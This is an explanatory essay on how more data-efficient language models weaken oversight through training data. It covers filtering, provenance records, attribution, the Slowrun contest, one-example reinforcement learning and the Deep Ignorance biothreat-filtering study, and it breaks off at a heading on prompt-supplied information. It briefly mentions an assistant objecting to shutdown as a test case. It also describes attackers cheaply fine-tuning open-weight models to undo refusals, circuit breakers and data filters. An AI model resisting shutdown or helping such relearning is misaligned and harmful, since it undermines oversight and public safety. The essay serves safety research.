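# What oversight loses when AI models learn from far less data

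## How people oversee a model through its training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns nearly everything it can do from text, so people who are responsible for these models or worried about them pay close attention to that text. Developers remove dangerous material before training. Auditors and regulators ask where the rest came from. When a finished model behaves badly, researchers look for the examples that caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, treats both filtering data and tracing behavior back to data as ways to keep a model under control.

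These practices developed around models that need trillions of words of training data. A model that learned from far less would be easier to inspect in some ways, but several of the tools used to inspect it could become much less dependable. Understanding why requires a rough knowledge of how developers build a model and when each tool is used.

### How developers build a language model

Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. The examples consist of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely next time. The software repeats this across an enormous corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of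 examples in the billions or trillions and the duration at weeks or months.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and then another stage to prepare the model for long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into an assistant, the team fine-tuned it, which means training it further on much smaller datasets. They used sample answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass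 a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the total for all training after the base model as 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the pretraining total.

Olmo 3 was trained on little data by current standards. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a pretraining run of about 12.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3, a Chinese model, was trained on 36 trillion, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), which adds that the developer of the later Qwen3.8 has not published a figure.

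A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. A user's prompt may include instructions, worked examples or whole documents, and the model responds to them, but the prompt doesn't change its weights. Some developers keep fine-tuning a model after release, or connect it to a database of recent facts.

### Where filters, provenance records and attribution come in

Data filtering software scans the corpus before training and discards whatever looks like material on the forget domain, the subject that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, removed text related to biological threats from a pretraining corpus. A filter can mistakenly discard harmless text or let through text that it should have caught. Its recall is the share of the unwanted material that it catches.

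Provenance is the record of where data came from, who or what produced it, and how it changed. Someone has to keep that record while the dataset is being built. *OriginBlame* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking the origin of individual records, lists among its limitations that users cannot add provenance to existing datasets. *DebugLM* (2026) points out that the explicit link between a piece of data and its source is also lost in training, once the data has been absorbed into the model's weights.

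Outsiders can see little of these records. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documentation of 41 entries, each a model or a group of related models with downloadable weights. Developers met the paper's criterion for disclosing the size of the pretraining data in 37 entries, but met its criterion for disclosing the mix of subjects in only three. Disclosure does not reliably improve with time. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure scores fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and the proportion of each, but Meta's later reports contain no equivalent. Developers may keep better records in private.

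Training data attribution is used after training to determine how a model would have behaved without particular data. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) distinguishes this from provenance metadata, which shows where data came from but cannot settle how it affected the model. The direct method of attribution is leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers remove an example, train the model again and compare the results. *LoRIF* (2026) used this method to measure the individual effects of just 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards. Random variation between training runs is large enough to obscure such effects, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times and averaged the results, which took 2,550 runs. This would be impractical for a model like the larger Olmo 3, whose pretraining took a month and a half on up to a thousand chips.

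Researchers therefore estimate an example's effect without retraining the model. The best-known technique is the influence function, a formula that approximates how a model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One test case was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a science fiction story about a lonely ship's computer named Hal.

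### Sample efficiency and its relatives

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if the teenager's 16 years of looking at the world count as preparation. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel doubts that this gap has narrowed much in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. Experiments with deliberately tiny corpora test this view.

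Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs, which is separate from how little data it needs. If a developer halves the computation used per token but still trains on every token, nothing changes for the person inspecting the corpus. A developer who trains on a small corpus many times uses less data but may use more computation.

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, as when a new cashier watches a colleague handle two refunds and then does the next one alone. A language model can learn from examples in a fine-tuning dataset, which change its weights, or from examples in the prompt, without changing them.

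In-context learning is any change in a model's behavior that comes from the prompt and doesn't change the weights. The model is like a substitute teacher who follows a note on the desk to seat Sam by the window. The next day, at another school, the note no longer applies. Someone who studied only the teacher's education wouldn't learn why Sam sat by the window, just as someone who studied only a model's training data wouldn't learn what instructions were in its prompt.

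### The argument that the tools weaken

The case for concern goes roughly like this.

1. People can get by with imperfect filters, patchy records and rough estimates because one example among billions hardly changes a model.
2. The fewer examples a model needs to acquire a behavior, the more each missed or unrecorded example matters.
3. Some of the examples that decide a behavior never enter a training set at all.
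4. So oversight through training data gets weaker as models learn from less.

There is decent evidence for the opening premise. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a typical output is spread over many training sequences rather than concentrated in a few. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for writing style. A model trained on a large corpus can also perform well after crude filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI reports that its blocklist removed about 10 percent of the training data with little harm to most benchmark scores.

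That last result, however, concerns harmless text that a filter removes by mistake, and is weaker evidence about harmful text that stays in. The premise holds for ordinary behavior, which thousands of similar documents support, but it is less certain for rare and unusual material. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can matter, even in a large training corpus.

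Suppose a corpus holds *N* documents on the forget domain, a filter has recall *r*, and the model needs *k* documents to learn the subject. The filter misses (1 − *r*)*N* documents, so it works only if that number is below *k*, which means *r* must exceed 1 − *k*/*N*. If the corpus holds 100,000 such documents and the model needs 5,000, any recall above 95 percent is enough. If the model needs only 50, recall must exceed 99.95 percent. These figures are invented, and real models learn gradually, from documents of very unequal value, but models that learn from fewer documents do seem to need filters with higher recall. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford raise the same concern in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), noting that good labels are expensive partly because "sample efficient models might learn from just a few mislabeled examples".

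They also describe compensating by setting the filter to remove more text, even though this loses more harmless text. A developer with trillions of tokens can probably spare that text, but one with a small, carefully chosen corpus may not be able to spare a tenth of its data.

Learning from far less data could even make attribution easier. *LMD3* (2024) states an assumption behind most attribution work, that the examples responsible for a behavior form a small set compared with the whole corpus. A model that picked up a habit from five documents fits that assumption much better than one that picked it up from half a million, and five strong causes ought to be easier to find than half a million weak ones. Finding them still depends on someone having kept the documents and on the estimates being accurate. An influence function approximates the effect of a very small change to the training data,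 and removing one of five decisive documents may not be a small change.

The claim about examples outside the training set is the hardest to get around, because improving the same kind of tools doesn't help. Even a filter with perfect recall has no effect on a document that a user pastes into the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a summary of the *Deep Ignorance* results, the project's lead author is enthusiastic about filtering but reports that no defense the team tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt.

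### Three things that "learning from less data" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from a phrase that covers three separate changes.

One is a smaller corpus, which may well help an inspector. The Singapore Consensus attributes the difficulty of curating current datasets to their web-scale size. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 150,000 years to get through the pretraining data of Olmo 3. A corpus of 200 million words, Patel's figure for a human childhood, would take the same reader under seven years, or a team of twenty about four months. Complete provenance records also become practical, and so does retraining without a suspicious document. In the filter example, if the corpus holds only 1,000 documents on the forget domain and the model needs 50, the required recall is back at 95 percent, and two people could check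 all 1,000 by hand.

Another is that a model needs fewer examples for each behavior. This alone does not reduce the amount of data an inspector has to search. A model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens can then learn a new skill from very few examples, which is close to current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by stronger ones. A fine-tuning set that small is easy to read, but an outsider who downloads a modified model often doesn't have it, and a thousand examples are easy to write, hide or lose. The bad case for a pretraining filter is a low ratio of *k* to *N*, which results when the number of examples needed falls but the corpus stays the same size.

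The remaining change is learning after training ends, either within a single prompt or through continual learning, which persists from one session to the next. Here the inspector may have no dataset to examine. The decisive example could be a web page the model retrieved or a remark in a private conversation. Somebody could log these examples as a kind of provenance record, but the logs would contain a lot of users' personal information and wouldn't exist until after the pre-release audit.

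A smaller corpus gives inspectors an advantage, but it won't necessarily come with the other two changes. Although sample efficiency makes a small corpus possible, developers may prefer to keep the large one and get a better model.

### An early study of data efficiency

Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe examined the wider question in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They distinguish an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance because it takes less data, from a performance effect, where someone with the same data gets a better system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies these ideas to computation and credits the earlier paper with introducing many of them.

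The 2020 paper gives no simple answer about misuse. When more people have access, so do more people with bad intentions. Its example is deepfakes. A technique that needed thousands of hours of video would be far less disruptive than one that worked from 32 frames, which already existed. But defenders gain access too, and the net effect depends on how far and how fast defenses improve.

They are more pessimistic about privacy. If a company can infer more from each piece of data, for instance that a customer is pregnant, each piece intrudes more, even if the company collects less data. The company also has more reason to keep its data when somebody asks for deletion. This is awkward for oversight, because detailed records would help an auditor most.

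According to the paper, a small corpus also has a drawback for robustness. A large dataset tends to include unusual cases simply because it is large. A developer who gets good performance from a small one may release a system trained on few such cases, and may not notice because the test data come from the same narrow collection. The paper recommends deliberately including rare cases in the evaluation. It also identifies a clear safety benefit of needing less data. Human judgment of a model's behavior is among the most expensive kinds of training data, so methods that rely on it become more practical when a model needs less of it.

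## Training on 100 million tokens, and on a single example

The worry about sample-efficient models depends on the claim that models now need fewer examples than they used to. This claim is hard to check against commercial models. A developer can improve a model by getting more out of each document, finding better documents or using more computation, and the finished model looks much the same in every case. Better evidence comes from experiments that hold the number of examples fixed. Some train a language model from scratch on a tiny corpus, and others train a pretrained model further on a single math problem.

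### A contest with a fixed corpus

NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest that Q Labs started in February 2026. Every contestant trains on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 3.4 means the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 30, and a loss of 3.0 means about 1 in 20.

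The name *NanoGPT Slowrun* plays on speedruns, contests to train a small model as fast as possible with no shortage of data. A method that takes a hundred times as long can't win a speedrun, however much it learns from each document. Slowrun's rules allow such methods. Three tracks cap training at 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, but the unlimited track allows up to 64 chips for a week. The baseline that contestants try to beat has 2.7 billion weights, takes about 47 minutes and $12 to train, and reaches a loss of 3.402.

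Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the work on which Q Labs based its baseline, found that training bigger models on a small corpus again and again soon stops helping. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. Extra passes lowered the loss for a while and then raised it, because the models overfitted, learning quirks of their training text at the expense of text in general. Even with the number of passes tuned for each model, one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

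What did help was regularization, a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update, so that a pattern needs steady support in the text to keep its place. The best setting for their larger models was more than 30 times the standard one. With it, bigger models did better again, and the loss followed a simple formula:

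loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

*N* is the number of weights in billions. The first term shrinks toward zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way on this corpus. A model with 1.4 billion weights is within 0.04 of that limit.

Kim and colleagues used ensembles to get below 3.43. An ensemble is several models trained separately on the same corpus from different random starting points, with their predictions averaged. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each got below 3.43, which no single model could do at any size. The estimated limit for a very large ensemble was 3.34, or 3.27 when each model was trained for more passes over the corpus with less weight decay. Their explanation, which draws on earlier theory, is that text contains many regularities that would each help with prediction, and a single model tends to learn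 only some of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

The standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match a method that combines large models with large ensembles. This figure compares the limits of fitted curves, so nobody has trained the model it describes. A more practical result comes from further training a pretrained model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble trained with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens outperformed the usual method on the full 73 billion.

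An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, which would put off most developers. But Kim and colleagues also distilled their ensemble by training one small model to imitate it. The small model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the benefit. Almost all the extra compute can therefore go into training, and someone who receives the small model can't tell from its size how much its developer got out of the data.

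### From fivefold to tenfold and beyond

The day after the Slowrun contest opened, an ensemble of eight models cut the loss to 3.264. Contestants then adjusted the architecture, trained each model for longer, and had each new member learn from the previous member as well as from the corpus. They also ran some of the middle layers several times before going on to the next. On March 19, the organizers announced in qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens, had matched what a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

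The unlimited record had fallen to 3.001 by late April. Researchers have since reported a 12.9-fold gain in the Slowrun setting, or 16-fold when they measured accuracy on simple question-answering tests instead of loss.

These are large gains for a few months' work, but they required far more computation. The April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times the chip-hours of the baseline. This makes a small corpus less of an advantage for an auditor. One full-time reader could feasibly get through 100 million tokens in about three years, but experiments that involve retraining the record-holder would be expensive. At the baseline's price per chip-hour, training it once would cost roughly $4,200. Repeating the 2,550 training runs of the attribution study *LoRIF* would cost about $31,000 with the baseline and more than $10 million with the record-holder.

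A tenfold gain in data efficiency calls for a better data filter unless the developer shrinks the corpus by as much. In the filter example, the corpus had 100,000 documents on the forget domain and the model needed 5,000 to learn it, so a recall of 95 percent was just good enough. After the gain, the model needs only 500. The same recall is still just good enough if the corpus also shrinks tenfold, but if the developer keeps the whole corpus, the filter must catch 99.5 percent of those documents.

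That calculation assumes that a gain in average loss applies equally to every subject. The contest doesn't test this, and a method that helps a model with common phrasing might do little for rare technical material. It is also unclear whether the gains hold at full size. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that theirs will persist with more data, while the Slowrun organizers call it an open question.

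### The distance from a human learner

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million words by adulthood, and the Slowrun corpus contains less than half that much language. The models trained on it are still far less capable than an educated adult. The March ensemble performed as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, which is poor by current standards.

If a leading model trains on 20 trillion tokens, and each token counts as a word, it learns from 100,000 times as many words as a person does. A thirteenfold gain in data efficiency, if it held at that scale, would reduce the ratio to about 8,000.

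The comparison is loose because a leading model and a human adult have similar abilities in few areas. The model has learned about far more subjects than any person could, while the person has had years of sight, touch and conversation that a word count leaves out. Still, people show that it is possible to learn from far less text, and developers have a growing reason to look for methods that do the same. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

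### Better data or better learners

If developers had been closing this gap all along, the history of pretraining should show it. Patel and Han (2026) checked this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly documented model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public corpus, then trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. Losses aren't comparable across different corpora, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

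Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could have used the new data with the old recipe and kept most of the benefit. The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later corpora were selected much more carefully from scrapes of the whole web, in some cases with software trained to predict which documents would improve a model.

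This is indirect evidence against the idea that modern learners need far fewer examples, because Patel and Han measured computation. Training computation is usually estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a 12-fold saving could come from fewer tokens, a smaller model or both. But most of the saving came from changing what the models read. If the learner itself has hardly changed, there is no particular reason to think it needs fewer documents about, say, nerve agents than it did in 2019.

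Patel and Han give reasons to be cautious about the recipe figure. Much of the work on models went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to absorb more mediocre text. A developer who filters so heavily that training takes dozens of passes over the remaining data may get a worse model than one who keeps a bigger, messier corpus. If so, filters would still have a large corpus to search, even if models could learn from far less data.

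Some recent designs improve the learner directly, so that it needs less data, but they save less computation than data, or none at all. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a model that runs its layers twice. It needed 233 billion tokens to match what a conventional model of about the same size reached with 400 billion, a 1.7-fold saving. But each token took twice the computation, so total computation was about 16 percent higher. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that reuses the computation from one position in a text when processing the next. It reports that a conventional model would need 1.38 times the tokens to match this one, but only 1.10 times the computation.

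Training a model with less computation doesn't necessarily mean training it on less data. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation. Working out how many documents a filter could safely miss would also require the number of training tokens.

### Why a falling loss doesn't settle it

The most striking recent evidence about pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist. It gives the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for developers who want to coordinate on safety. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI's figures measure the same kind of thing as the Slowrun scores.

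In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's figures can't show whether its models have begun to learn much more from each example, because OpenAI kept only the test fixed. Slowrun also fixes the training corpus, so a contestant can't lower the loss by adding data. OpenAI could have lowered its loss with more tokens, bigger models, more computation, or a different mix of text. The test consists of code from OpenAI's own codebase, so putting more code in the training data would probably help. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code as an example of the unglamorous decisions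 behind such gains, and wishes the chart showed the loss against training computation instead of dates. A chart for judging sample efficiency would show the loss against the number of distinct training tokens.

The bend may also have a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. If so, some of the research may well have improved sample efficiency, but we can't separate that effect from the others using the curve.

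The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and that the set of test code is small. He doubts the acceleration is an artifact, and so far there is little reason to think it is.

He also notes how little the loss changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly over those almost three years. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If models can change that much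 after pretraining, it matters how few examples the change requires.

### One problem about a sail

Reinforcement learning can require only one training example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized for mathematics. They first trained it on 1,209 math problems and ranked the problems by how much its success rate on each varied during training. Then they went back to the original model and trained it on a single problem.

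The software copies the problem 128 times to fill a batch, and the model writes eight answers to each copy. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the official solution and 0 if it doesn't. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-than-average answers more likely, and repeats the process.

| Training data | MATH500 score | Average of six math benchmarks |
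|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Two problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on the best single problem worked about as well as training on all 1,209. Wang and colleagues found similar improvements with three other models, one of them from the Llama family, and with a second reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on one math problem also improved results outside mathematics. It raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2 percent.

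The top-ranked problem, which also worked well, is ordinary. It gives a rule for the pressure of wind on a sail and asks for a wind speed. The original model could already do nearly all of it, and when it made a mistake, it was usually in the last step, a cube root. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly off. The correct value is about 12.7, which the original model gave in most of its attempts.

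The training run used very little human-written data, but a great deal of text that the model wrote itself. At 1,024 answers per step, the model had written well over a million solutions to the sail problem before it began to overfit, after about 1,400 steps. Its answers to that problem then became a multilingual jumble with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to the test questions stayed readable and accurate. A provenance record that listed the training set would have a single row and leave out nearly all the text used to adjust the weights.

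### Teaching or eliciting

A training example can teach a model something new, or it can bring out an ability or tendency the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation in one attempt out of ten. Training that raises this to nine out of ten makes it far more useful, but the model already had a method for solving the equation.

Several of Wang and colleagues' controls suggest that training elicited skills the model already had. Training on almost any single problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics also improved performance in the others, which would be unexpected if the model were only learning the content of that problem.

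Another control removed the reward and kept only the entropy term, a part of the usual training objective that encourages the model to vary its answers. The model then had no information about which answers were correct, but it still gained 27.4 points on MATH500, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on the best single problem. It seems unlikely to have learned any mathematics this way.

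Some of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A model that works out the right answer but presents it in the wrong form gets no credit, and Wang and colleagues say that for some problems the improvement may come mainly from fixing the format. They found that format accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full pool. The sail problem still produced gains beyond those from formatting. Another check separated the effect from "grokking", in which a model suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, whereas most of the gain here came from the part of the objective that rewards correct answers.

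The evidence for elicitation isn't conclusive. Success on the training problem approached 100 percent within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for many hundreds more. With another of the high-ranked problems, the average over the six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A model that writes a million solutions may be building new skills through practice as well as drawing on existing ones. A cleaner test would use the same problem to train a model whose pretraining corpus contained no mathematics. If the training only elicits existing skills, that model should barely improve.

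Later work mostly describes training as elicitation without running that test. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects and skills did better than any natural one, and the method beat training on larger datasets across various reasoning benchmarks. These results make the choice of example look more important than it did in the earlier experiments, and they mean that an inspector can't judge what an example will do from its apparent subject. Raschka also describes later training as elicitation, in which the model gains access to knowledge supplied by pretraining.

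### A behavior with two causes

Elicitation makes it hard to tell which data caused a behavior. Qwen's skill at mathematics after training on one problem depends both on the pretraining corpus, which presumably supplied the mathematics, and on the later training that brought it out. An auditor who searched only the corpus would find plenty of mathematics but no reason why the score doubled, and the later training set, a single question about a sail, wouldn't explain the skill on its own either.

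The MATH500 score can't be divided into a percentage due to pretraining and a percentage due to the single problem. Without the problem, the score drops from 73.6 to 36.0, a loss of 37.6 points. Without pretraining, the model would almost never produce a correct answer, so it would never earn a reward and would lose nearly all of the 73.6 points. Each loss correctly measures what happens when one cause is missing, but the two add up to far more than the score itself.

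Leave-one-out retraining can also miss a sufficient cause. Suppose an auditor takes the full set of 1,209 problems, removes the one that works best alone, and retrains the model. Many of the remaining 1,208 could have the same effect, so the score would barely move and the auditor would conclude that the removed problem had no effect. That would be correct for this training run but a bad guide to what the problem could do in someone else's.

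Removing a subject from the pretraining corpus is more effective if a handful of later examples can only elicit what the model learned from that corpus. The examples then have little to bring out, however sample-efficient the later training is. The filter is much less useful if they can teach the subject from scratch. Dangerous biology is a better test of this than mathematics, because developers have already tried filtering it out, while no developer would remove mathematics.

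## Filtering biological-weapons knowledge out of a model

A developer who filters a subject out of the pretraining corpus assumes that the model won't easily learn it later. The most thorough public test of that assumption is *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published in August 2025. They trained matching models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

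Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen users' questions and the model's answers. Someone with a copy of the weights can switch off the screening and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights). If the knowledge was never in the weights, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of just recovering it.

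### A blocklist and a classifier

The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It is a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics and a larger set of general biology papers for comparison.

The first stage of filtering was a blocklist. A language model read about 15,000 of the papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and further checks cut the list to 6,178. The software then flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4 percent of the pretraining corpus. Matching words takes little compute, but it can't separate worrying papers from harmless ones that use the same vocabulary.

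The second stage was a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. It scored each flagged document in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk's score exceeded a threshold. Documents that passed went back into the corpus. The researchers set the threshold very low because they would rather lose harmless text than keep dangerous text. Good labels are hard to get at this scale, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical problem.

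They tried several combinations of the blocklist and the classifier. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist, so it removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more science. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, with other documents replacing those the filters removed.

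Running both stages on the whole corpus took 0.83 percent as much computation as training one model, and the weak filter took 0.61 percent. About half of the 0.83 percent went into writing artificial examples to train the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or nearly a fifth of the chip-hours needed to train a model. The chips probably sat idle for most of that time, since ordinary processors do the word matching. Either way, the computing required is not a serious objection to filtering.

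### What the filtered models still knew

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a stricter format, which never shows the model the four options together and counts the one it assigns the highest probability as its answer.

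| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, stricter format | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

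In the stricter format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because some shortcuts remained in the questions. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The weak filter raised the average score on the general tests, but mostly because of a single reading test, so the increase isn't good evidence that filtering makes models smarter.

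However, the unfiltered model was not an expert. The researchers kept its training modest to save money for more experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, gets 65 percent on the same multiple-choice questions. Filtering a stronger model would mean keeping out more knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

The results may not extend beyond factual knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of a corpus and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterward. *Deep Ignorance* tested one of these models, which has 1.7 billion weights, and found it only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart and much more vulnerable to prompts full of harmful examples. The paper suggests that precise facts come from a small set of documents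 that a filter can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes requires no special knowledge. If so, a filter that works for virology may not improve a model's character.

### Teaching the subject back

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio papers. The longest attack used two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the subject but remained noticeably behind the unfiltered one.

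Circuit breaking, another safeguard, did much worse than filtering. It trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes incoherent when a forbidden topic comes up. A little fine-tuning on the papers undid this training, and so did fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The same articles taught the filtered models nothing about the topic removed from their training data.

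Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but an attacker could afford many more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The $100 figure may be slightly too low, since the models were still behind when the run ended, but a run several times as long would still be cheap.

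*Deep Ignorance* largely accepts this and argues that the real obstacle is obtaining data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

Sample efficiency threatens this part of the case for filtering most directly. If a future model needed a tenth as much text to learn the missing subject, an attacker would need about 2,400 papers instead of 24,000. The computation was already a minor barrier, and collecting the data would become one too.

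Bigger models tend to be more sample-efficient, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more fine-tuning to recover filtered knowledge. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the trained models on the missing proteins. Even the largest recovered for about $80 or less. One likely reason the larger models needed more fine-tuning is that recovery meant matching an unfiltered model of the same size, which is a harder target for a large model. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, however, had found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover.

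Developers may also be able to slow relearning. *Deep Ignorance* tested adding documents full of false biology to the training data, to fill the gap with wrong beliefs. This didn't help overall, and it often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the documents made the model better at guessing. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success. While pretraining a model with a billion weights on a filtered corpus, they regularly interrupted the normal updates with reversed ones that made medical text less likely. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. That could offset a large gain in sample efficiency. So far, though, the result concerns medical text in general, in a model much smaller than those developers release.

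### Supplying the information in the prompt

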